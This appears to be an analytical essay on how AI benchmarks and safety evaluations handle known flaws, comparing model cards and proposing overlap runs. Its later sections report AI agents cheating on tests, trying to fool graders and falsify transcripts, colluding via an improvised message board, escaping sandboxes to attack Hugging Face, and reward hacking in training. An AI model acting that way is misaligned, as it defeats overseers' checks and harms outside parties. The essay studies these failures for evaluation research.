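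None of these documents defends keeping an old module so that results stay comparable over time. NIST calls the certificate "the benchmark for the module-compliant configuration", but it means a reference for checking which version someone is using. The pressure to freeze a configuration comes from a wish to run exactly what the laboratory tested. AI safety evaluation results likewise apply only to the model, safeguards and software that the testers examined. FedRAMP's policy already lets people patch first and requires new testing by a deadline. The shortened retest would be harder to copy in AI. A laboratory can check an encryption algorithm against known correct answers, but a small change to a language model can affect its behaviour on tasks that nobody thought to test again.

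### Intrusion datasets with wrong labels

In research on network intrusion, the flaws were in the benchmark dataset itself. Intrusion detectors try to pick out attacks in network traffic. Researchers train and test them on recorded traffic in which each connection is labeled as harmless or with the name of an attack. KDD-Cup99, one of the first public datasets of this kind, appeared in 1999. *Network Intrusion Detection*, a later analysis of the field, traces the criticism of KDD-Cup99 to a review by McHugh in 2000 and a further analysis by Tavallaee and colleagues in 2009. Researchers used the dataset widely despite the criticism. A derived version, NSL-KDD, fixed only some of its shortcomings.

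CICIDS2017 was a more modern dataset, with five days of traffic from July 2017 and 14 types of attack. Its creators used the program CICFlowMeter to group the traffic into flows, each an exchange between two computers, and to calculate about 80 measurements per flow. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found systematic errors in how the flows were constructed and labelled, and released corrected data. For instance, if the program splits one connection in two, a harmless leftover could be labelled as an attack.

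In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined how common such errors were in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and released improved versions. They noted that researchers depend heavily on benchmark datasets to track progress. The 2025 survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists more faults that users had reported in the two datasets, including duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps.

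The errors substantially changed detectors' reported performance, according to work by Lanvin and colleagues summarised in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026). The paper still counts CICIDS2017 among the most used benchmarks in its field. Its own experiments use the corrected release, with further duplicates and contradictory labels removed. But cleaning a dataset can't add attacks that it lacks. The cleaned version has about 1.4 million harmless flows but only 104 web attacks. The test set contains 32 of those attacks, so each one changes the detection rate for that type by about 3 percentage points. The experiments leave out another attack, Heartbleed, because only 11 examples remained.

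Keeping the original files did not make results comparable either. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compares the number of flows of each type in the original CICIDS2017 release with the numbers in published experiments. The counts differed, and some researchers had left out whole types of attack. Two papers could therefore both report CICIDS2017 scores for detectors tested on different data.

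None of these works gives comparability as the reason people kept using flawed data. It is a plausible motive, as with any shared test, but good alternatives were also scarce. Engelen and colleagues describe the lack of representative modern traffic as one of the field's most intractable problems. Some researchers may also not have known about the corrections. The dataset's popularity is weak evidence that people ignored the errors, because some users work with a corrected version. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), for example, compares results on the original and refined versions.

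Wrong labels do extra damage when researchers use the same dataset for training and testing. This is clearest in a neighbouring field, the detection of vulnerable code. *VulValidate* (2026) corrected the labels in two collections of code and ran five detectors on each. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of real vulnerabilities a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Correcting both the training and the test labels lowered F1 for all five detectors on one collection and for four on the other. On the corrected test data, four of the five detectors scored higher on each collection after training on corrected labels than after training on the original ones.

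The old labels had therefore inflated most detectors' scores while making their training less effective. Part of the change came from dropping some examples, so wrong labels do not account for all of it. On one collection, however, training on the corrected data still helped four detectors when the researchers left every relabelled example out of the test. If agents on the BIRD benchmark also learned from wrong answers, researchers would have to retrain them on correct examples to find out how good they could have been, because re-scoring the existing agents on corrected questions would not show this.

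## What AI developers report when a safety evaluation changes

AI developers usually publish a document with each new model, called a model card or system card, that describes how they tested it. They can use the card to tell readers that a safety test has changed, whereas people who download an old dataset may never hear that somebody has corrected it. These cards are the best public evidence of what developers do when a test becomes too easy or turns out to be faulty, though each company decides what to include in its own.

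### Comparing two models after the test has changed

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives five automated safety results, each as a change from Gemini 3.0 Pro. None is larger than 0.33 percentage points. Google notes that it has refined its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives and has updated its prompt sets, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier Gemini cards.

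The comparison with an older model that appears next to this warning is sound if Google ran both models on the improved test. Suppose that on this test the new model, B, has a rate of breaking the safety rules that is 2 points lower than that of its predecessor, A. That difference does not depend on A's score on the old test, and any flaw that affects both models equally cancels out.

Google probably re-ran Gemini 3.0 Pro, since the table would make little sense otherwise, though it does not say so outright. Developers can re-run their old models more easily than outsiders can because they keep them.

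Differences from successive cards can't simply be added together. If model B was 2 points better than A on one version of the company's test, and model C is 1 point better than B on the next version, C isn't necessarily 3 points better than A. Nobody has tested A and C on the same version, and a point on the newer test may represent more or less improvement than a point on the older one.

The Gemini cards also leave out the violation rates, which makes the changes hard to interpret. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a September card, the score for safety in several languages is 5.4 points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, which Google calls a slight regression. That description is reasonable if the violation rate rose from 40% to 45.4%, but a rise from 1% to 6.4% would make violations more than six times as common. Google says its staff reviewed the flagged content and found that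 the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The improved grader therefore still raises false alarms, which may account for some of the 5.4 points.

The warning about comparability is worded identically in the February and September cards, and in both it refers to results "below" although the table is above it. A footnote in the September card also describes the tone score as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, while the column heading names Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google evidently copies text from one card to the next, so the warning is weak evidence that any particular test changed between two releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list gives August 13, 2026 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and September 2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google may have revised its evaluations in those 20 days, or the warning may refer to revisions made months earlier.

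To assess the most severe risks of Gemini 3.8 Flash, such as help with biological weapons, Google relied on its results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It had found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model, so it concluded that this model was also unlikely to reach Google's danger thresholds. This saves work, but any flaw in the tests of the older model carries over to the conclusion about the newer one.

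### OpenAI's two sets of disallowed requests

Before dropping an old safety test, OpenAI reported results from both it and its replacement in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025). Both tests consist of requests for content that OpenAI forbids, such as hateful material or advice on crimes. Recent models handled the older "Standard" set almost perfectly, so it was saturated, meaning that it no longer showed small changes in safety. The newer set, "Production Benchmarks", which OpenAI had introduced with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, contains longer conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use. OpenAI wrote that it planned to stop publishing results from the Standard set "in the near future".

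On the Standard set, OpenAI discussed two small gaps between its reasoning model and its predecessor and attributed neither to a real change in safety. On the harder Production Benchmarks, however, the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and significantly better on two kinds of illicit request. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation failures and judged them to be low in severity.

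Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), dated November 12, dropped the Standard set. It reports only the Production Benchmarks and says they were introduced because the old set was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, does the same under the heading "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". That heading appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of October 7, and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) of October 26. This suggests that the Production Benchmarks were still in use.

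OpenAI kept the name "Production Benchmarks" but changed what the main score measures. In November 2025 it was the share of responses that did not contain disallowed output. By September 2026 it was a "safe completion rate" that covered a model's actions as well as its responses. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. Like Google, it provides a new comparison by including scores for older models in the new table.

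Those older models may have changed since their release. OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of its predecessors, so their figures can differ from those it published at launch. The choice of version can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of its predecessor, one from August 15 and one from October 3. The new model beat the August version on every evaluation in the table, but it did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance.

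### Tests built from older models' failures

A comparison can be biased against one model even when both get the same prompts. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle their own random 10% of prompts. If a tester collects the first model's failures and gives them to both, the first model will fail every time and the second only 10% of the time. In practice the bias is smaller, because models share weaknesses and may respond differently when given the same prompt again. It also fades once the comparison no longer includes the models whose failures supplied the prompts.

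The same problem affects OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. Attacking models were told to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI notes that lower refusal rates are expected for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from how the prompts were written, not from greater safety. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to refuse one attacker's prompts, but it does not remove the bias against the older models. Astra also improved on its predecessors in a separate test, which is better evidence because the attackers adjusted their approach to each model over several turns.

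In the same card, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. The newer automated test it relies on was introduced only with GPT-5.6, but already has little room left to show improvement. The share of attacks through outside content that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and counted a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeded. Attackers succeeded in 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on. A developer that drops every saturated test may have to replace its tests with each generation of models, leaving none in use long enough to show a trend.

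OpenAI has also updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model respects restrictions and tells users the truth about its work. On September 22 it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated versions to an appendix, so Astra has scores on both the old and updated versions. By October 7 a test called "Blocker Deception" had taken the place of "Coding Deception", which appeared in the original Astra card. Readers cannot tell from the headings alone whether OpenAI wrote a new test or renamed the old one.

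### Correcting a health test for long answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has a known flaw. Graders award points for each useful item in an answer, so a longer answer has more chances to score even if the extra length does not help the patient. OpenAI corrects for this by treating 2,000 characters as the standard length:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (characters − 2,000) / 500

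For the main version of HealthBench, k is 2.99 points. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points instead of losing them.

The correction reverses the ranking of two models. GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After adjustment, GPT-5.5 falls to 56.5 and Sol rises to 57.0. The flaw had helped GPT-5.5 more because its answers were longer.

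OpenAI reports the adjusted score, the raw score and the average answer length together. Readers can compare the raw scores with earlier raw scores or use the adjusted ones, and they can check the arithmetic. It is harder to judge whether 2.99 is the right penalty, because some answers have good reason to be long.

A second correction in the same card is less informative. On September 22, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. It marked and dated the change beside the table, but did not print the old values or explain what the misconfiguration was. Readers can tell that the earlier scores are out of date, but they need the original card to see how large the error was.

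### Reusing an old refusal test

xAI, which makes the Grok models, took the simplest approach and used an old test again. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, the company reused the refusal evaluation from its Grok 4 card. The evaluation has several thousand single requests that violate xAI's policy, in six languages, and a separate model decides whether Grok helped or refused.

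Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00, which after rounding means it helped with fewer than one request in 200, or at most 19 in a set of 4,000. The card lists Grok 4's results beside Grok 4.20's for several other tests but not for this one, so readers have to look up the earlier card to make the comparison that reusing the test allows. They must also assume that xAI kept the same grader, because xAI does not say whether it did.

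A later model can't do noticeably better than 0.00, so the test is now useful only as a regression test, to detect a decline in safety. It provides little evidence of how a model behaves in harder situations. On AgentHarm, a public test in which an agent receives openly malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 30%. On AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time. If xAI had published only the result of the reused test, its model would have looked almost perfectly safe.

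xAI changed another evaluation, an automated audit in which one model puts Grok into difficult situations. It revised the software behind the audit to make the situations more realistic. One measure is how often Grok cooperates with misuse when its operator's instructions encourage it. The rate was 16% for Grok 4, 20% for Grok 4.1 and 32% for Grok 4.20. xAI attributes the increase to the new model's greater obedience to such instructions. That explanation is plausible if xAI ran all three models with the revised software. If it copied the older figures from earlier audits, the greater realism could account for some of the increase. The card does not settle which of these xAI did.

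### Anthropic's corrected scores

Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges, of which Anthropic runs 35. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, includes a note under the Cybench chart that the numbers may not match earlier ones because Anthropic had found grading errors that marked successful submissions as wrong.

The old errors made Anthropic's models look less capable of hacking than they were, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating their ability. Correcting the errors can only have raised the earlier models' scores, so it narrowed the gap between those models and the new one. This makes it less likely that Anthropic made the correction to flatter its new model. Anthropic did not report how many submissions the errors affected, how much any score changed, or whether it re-graded old answers or ran the older models again.

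Mythos Preview passed all 35 challenges in each of 10 attempts. The grader marked all 350 attempts as successes, so it cannot have rejected a correct answer, although it could have accepted a wrong one. By then Anthropic considered Cybench too easy to be informative about its best models, so the corrected figures probably had little influence on its decision about Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not discuss whether the errors had influenced decisions about earlier models.

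Anthropic also found and corrected a configuration error in its tests of whether models can do AI research, which include tasks such as making a program run faster or training a small language model. The error limited every model to 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) of working text, even models that can handle a million. Anthropic retested Claude Opus 4.6 without the error and reported that the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions about risk. Its table has only the new scores, so readers need the Opus 4.6 card to see what changed.

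Anthropic explained another choice in the same table more fully. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up in the standard harness and a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up in the standard harness. Using the same harness for both models keeps the comparison fair, and in the standard harness Mythos Preview's speed-up is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

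Anthropic published Opus 4.6's results from both the standard harness and an experimental one. The standard result, which is the comparable figure, would on its own have left readers with far too low an estimate of the model's ability. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell short of the eight-hour mark in the standard harness but passed the 40-hour mark in the experimental one.

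Anthropic has also corrected descriptions of its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on June 9, gave "max" as the effort setting at which Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench. Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days later. The score did not change, but anyone reproducing it from the original description would have used the wrong configuration.

### Looking for a stated reason

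Anthropic comes closest to giving comparability as a reason for keeping a test with a known weakness. Its recent models exceed the best human performance on the whole group of AI research tasks, so the tasks are now too easy to show that a model is safely below the danger threshold. This weakness does not make the scores wrong, and Anthropic still reported results for Mythos Preview "to have a point of comparison" with previous models. It left out tasks with capped scores because they no longer separated recent models, and it did not use the remaining results in deciding about the threshold.

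For some older biology tests, Anthropic said only that it had not changed how they worked. Keeping them the same mattered because one result was very close to the 0.80 cut-off above which Anthropic considers a score on a long virology task notable. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic could plausibly have left the tests alone to keep results comparable or to save work.

None of the developers' statements discussed here reports a decision to leave a known error in a safety test to keep scores comparable. The cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.20 contain no such statement. This finding is limited to those four cards, which span ten months, and does not cover the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2.

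Readers should also expect a null result if developers make such decisions privately, because companies rarely publish the faults they know about and have not fixed. Counting the grading errors reported in cards is a poor way to rank companies, since a company that reports several may check its graders more carefully than its rivals do. Anthropic's note on Cybench shows that a published safety score can contain errors for some time before the developer discloses them.

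Cards also contain little information about tests whose results a company doesn't publish. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would stop publishing its Standard set, but that doesn't mean it stopped using the set. It still checks new models privately against old attacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and on new attacks. OpenAI may therefore have an unbroken series of scores that outsiders have never seen.

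Motives are even harder to identify, although the direction of a change gives some indication. OpenAI replaced a test that its models passed almost perfectly with one on which they scored lower, so it probably was not trying to look better. Google's motive for its general warning is less clear, because the warning helps readers avoid false comparisons but also makes it harder for them to hold the company to its earlier scores.

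OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test.

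Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a bad sign, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows. Whether they become more misleading depends on how models behave when they recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a rise in recognition can hide a decline in safety, and equal scores on the same test will not mean that two models are equally safe. More frequent recognition gives OpenAI a reason to check GPT-6.2 Astra's result with evidence that the model is less likely to recognise as a test, such as records of its ordinary work, but it does not prove that the score hides a decline.

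## What capable AI agents do with flaws left in a test

A model that recognises a test may also look for faults in it. If newer agents find loopholes that older ones missed, the error in a frozen test will grow, as in the invented case where only the newer model fooled the grader. According to records of real evaluations, this has happened in some tests but not in others.

### Loopholes that only some models used

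In late 2025, CAISI, NIST's AI centre, searched its old evaluation logs for tasks that agents had passed in ways the testers did not intend. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case.

On the hacking test Cybench, GPT-5 passed three times by looking up answers online, and the slightly older o3 did so once. Nine other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, never did. Write-ups of many of the challenges were already online, but this flaw did not affect scores until a model searched for them and found them. That fits the prediction, although four cases are very few and CAISI did not run every model the same number of times.

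The results from SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, do not fit this pattern. On two of 498 tasks, o3 looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. On five others, o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem, for instance by disabling a check. CAISI found no passes of either kind by GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison. Even o4-mini gained only 1 percentage point from its five tasks.

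In a third test, CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through one particular security hole. The grader checked what had happened to the server but not how, so agents could pass some tasks without using the hole. GPT-4o and o1 did this, as did several newer models. A loophole that easy to exploit would affect the first scores on a frozen benchmark as well as the later ones.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench answers without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. Attempts to cheat therefore inflate a score only when the test has a loophole that works. CAISI warns that it may have missed some cases.

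### Whether better models cheat more often

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by newer models in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts as cheating any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope. Every model tried to cheat in at least some runs. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, which would be about 67.

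More capable models did not attempt to cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so the actual rates are probably higher than those reported. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in them. Asking the models would not have been enough to identify cheating, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

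Even if agents try to exploit a test's flaws at a constant rate, the test's error can grow, because stronger agents may succeed more often. The best evidence comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks how each agent reached its answer. It contains 898 security holes in real software. Agents must turn each one into a working attack and show that they have broken in by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. Another grader then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the assigned hole and not an easier one.

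A test without that second check would count every captured flag as a success. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points this would add to each model's score.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the assigned hole | Points added without the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 1.2 |
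| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.2 |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by about 7 points with the second check and would have risen by 16 without it, so a team using the simpler grader would have measured more than twice the real gain. The simpler grader's error grew mainly because the strongest models captured far more flags. The weaker models used a hole other than the assigned one for at least as large a share of their flags. GLM-5.1 did so for 7 of its 11 flags, compared with 90 of 210 for GPT-5.5.

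Whether those extra flags are errors depends on what the testers want to know. Wang and colleagues consider finding a different vulnerability an important ability in itself. The simpler count is more valid for a tester who only wants to know whether an agent can break into a piece of software.

Cheating can also make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours when METR counted them as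 successes.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the uncertainty range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

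The unexploited flaws that models are most likely to exploit later are therefore those that take skill to exploit. But a newer model can cheat less than its predecessor, so a team can't estimate the error in its latest score by extrapolating from the errors in earlier ones.

### ExploitGym and the July 2026 incident

Some tests contain tasks that nobody can solve as intended. Wang and colleagues warned in their paper that this might be true of ExploitGym, because they did not have a known solution for every task and some of the security holes might not be exploitable.

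In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with tens of thousands of agents working in parallel. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating through an improvised message board. Some agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

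OpenAI later checked the warning about impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI calls the difficult tasks a significant factor in leading agents to probe their surroundings.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On whether the benchmark contributed, it concludes that an impossible task drives agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol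 to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents.

The agents mainly tried to find out how the grader worked. They had already found a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags because OpenAI had left out the second check. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the check, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale tests in which an agent falsified the recorded result of an action. That is a problem for anyone who relies on transcripts to find cheating, although the investigators found no successful large-scale deception.

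A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the models solved 239 tasks between them and left 659 unsolved. OpenAI later counted only 198 unsolved tasks, and a better model may solve some of those too.

Agents may also have solved some tasks that can't be solved in the intended way. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the security holes can't be exploited, which would be at least 269 tasks. OpenAI's lower figure could be consistent with this estimate if agents captured some of those flags through other holes, because OpenAI's grader did not distinguish those captures from intended solutions.

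Besides impossible tasks, OpenAI names the models' persistence and messages from other agents as causes. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, and an agent that can't solve its task may keep working long enough to find the board. Most agents with unsolved tasks probably never took part. If OpenAI spread even 20,000 runs evenly over the benchmark, about 4,400 of them had one of the 198 tasks, more than three times the number of agents on the board.

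How dangerous an impossible task is evidently also depends heavily on the agents' instructions and harness. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI and METR both discuss the impossible tasks, but neither gives comparability as a reason for keeping them. METR calls them unintentional and explains that it can be hard to determine whether a security hole is exploitable. That difficulty is a more likely reason for their presence than a wish to preserve a trend, since ExploitGym was only about two months old and OpenAI had few past scores to keep comparable. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the benchmark from running at all, which also stopped any series of scores from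 continuing.

### When a flaw is dangerous as well as misleading

A team might need to remove impossible tasks from a test because of what agents do when they can't complete them. In the July incident, such agents spent hours or days looking for something else that would work. A team concerned only with the trend would have little reason to remove these tasks, since a fixed share of them need not change the ranking of the models.

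How much a flaw distorts scores is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A wrong answer key in a multiple-choice exam may lower every model's score by several points, but it gives a model nothing to attack. An impossible task that lowers scores by a fraction of a point can lead to a break-in if the agent has powerful tools and can reach other computers.

AISI has had two such problems. In one evaluation, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model persistently tried to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. According to AISI, this set off a security alert but did no damage.

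The second case was more serious. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they should not be counted as independent failures.

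In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented every case.

AISI also gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the clearest example of an old test setting becoming more dangerous as models improved, but AISI's stated reason for the setting was realism, not comparability with earlier results.

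### Broken tasks in training

A flaw can do more lasting harm in training than in a test. An evaluation normally records what a model does without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards successful attempts, so a model that passes a flawed task by breaking the rules becomes more likely to break them again.

OpenAI describes a task from the training of its models in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make the post show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. The grader detected the correct time and gave the reward.

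OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The increase does not show how much the broken tasks contributed to it, because agents also learned to cheat on tasks that worked. In one of those, an agent earned a reward by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate.

Broken training tasks also contributed to the first message boards. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, some training tasks depended on files that the agents could not reach. One agent left a note in a shared system asking others to upload a missing file, and other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels like this, and that this probably made the idea of using them more obvious to agents during the July tests.

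OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A new model may therefore have practiced exploiting faults before a developer runs it on a frozen test. If the developer also reuses the test's tasks for training, a loophole that once only raised a score could teach the model to look for others.

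### The case for imperfect tasks

Removing every unsolvable task would have its own drawbacks. A benchmark limited to problems with known solutions can't measure whether an agent does something no person has done. Wang and colleagues point out that the lack of complete solutions to many ExploitGym tasks also helps protect the benchmark from contamination.

Real work also includes impossible tasks, so an agent that can recognise them is useful. A security engineer, for example, has to decide whether a vulnerability is exploitable before spending a week on it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early on ExploitGym because they judged the vulnerability unexploitable. Even if they were right, the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure, just as it would if they had given up on a solvable task. To reward good judgement, the testers would need to know which tasks are impossible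 and give credit for identifying them.

Imperfect tests can also expose bad behaviour before a model's release. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so visibly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's statement before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

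These are good reasons to include some impossible tasks on purpose, in an environment built on the assumption that the agent will try to escape, but weaker reasons to leave unidentified impossible tasks in a test of ability. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks did show how the agents would behave, but people at Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences.

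## How to change a test and keep the trend

A team that removes a dangerous task or corrects a grader can keep using its old scores if it measures how much the change shifts them. Teams usually do this with an overlap run, scoring the same systems on the old and new versions of the test. NAEP did this in 1988 to explain its reading anomaly, and Buchanan and colleagues did it with 19 agents when they repaired Terminal-Bench.

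### An overlap run step by step

1. The team chooses bridge systems, the models that will take both versions. They should range from weak to strong, because a repair can shift scores unevenly, as it did on Terminal-Bench.
2. It runs every bridge system on both versions within a short period, with the same settings and number of attempts. A score published two years ago is a poor substitute, since the harness or the model behind the name may have changed.
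3. If it wants to change two things, such as the tasks and the harness, it tests each change alone as well as both together.
4. It compares the two scores of each system, because an average can hide large movements in opposite directions.
5. It publishes both series, along with the bridge systems' scores on each version, so that readers can check the conversion.

A handful of bridge systems gives only a rough estimate of how much a repair changes scores. Suppose a repair raises scores by 5 points on average, but individual systems' gains vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average gain of four bridge systems then has a standard error of 2 points (4 divided by the square root of 4), and reducing that to 1 point takes 16 systems. Even if the average gain were known exactly, it would differ from an individual system's gain by more than 4 points about a third of the time.

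Re-running models takes time as well as money. According to METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model six times on each task, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. This should take about a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious attempts.

### Re-grading saved transcripts

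If only the grader has changed, the team can apply the new one to saved records of old attempts. This takes little work, and even models that nobody can run any more get a new score. But the records must contain everything the new grader checks. A list of the commands an agent typed may not show what was on the machine at the end, so it is safer to save the final files too.

Re-grading gives wrong results when the old model would have behaved differently under the new conditions. This is clearest when a repair rewrites a task's instructions, which is why Epoch AI had to re-run models on its misstated FrontierMath problem. Re-grading also fails when the new time limit is longer, because a transcript that ends at the old limit doesn't show what the agent would have done next. The effect of test feedback is easier to overlook. If an agent could run the old tests while it worked and stopped as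 soon as they passed, a stricter grader would fail it for mistakes it might have corrected after seeing stricter tests.

The re-grading program can also misread old records, as Liu found with τ²-bench. A simple check is to re-run just one model that is still available and compare its new score with its re-graded one. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the re-graded scores of withdrawn models probably contain a similar error.

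Teams that re-grade attempts to remove credit for cheating have to treat old and new models alike. Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview cheating in two ways it had not seen before in its AI research tests. The model moved its computation outside the timed part of the program in one case, and found the grader's test data and trained on it in the other. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts from its final scores. When a team discovers a trick in a new model's attempts, it should search the old transcripts for it too. Otherwise only the new model loses credit for the trick, which makes progress look slower than it was.

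### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

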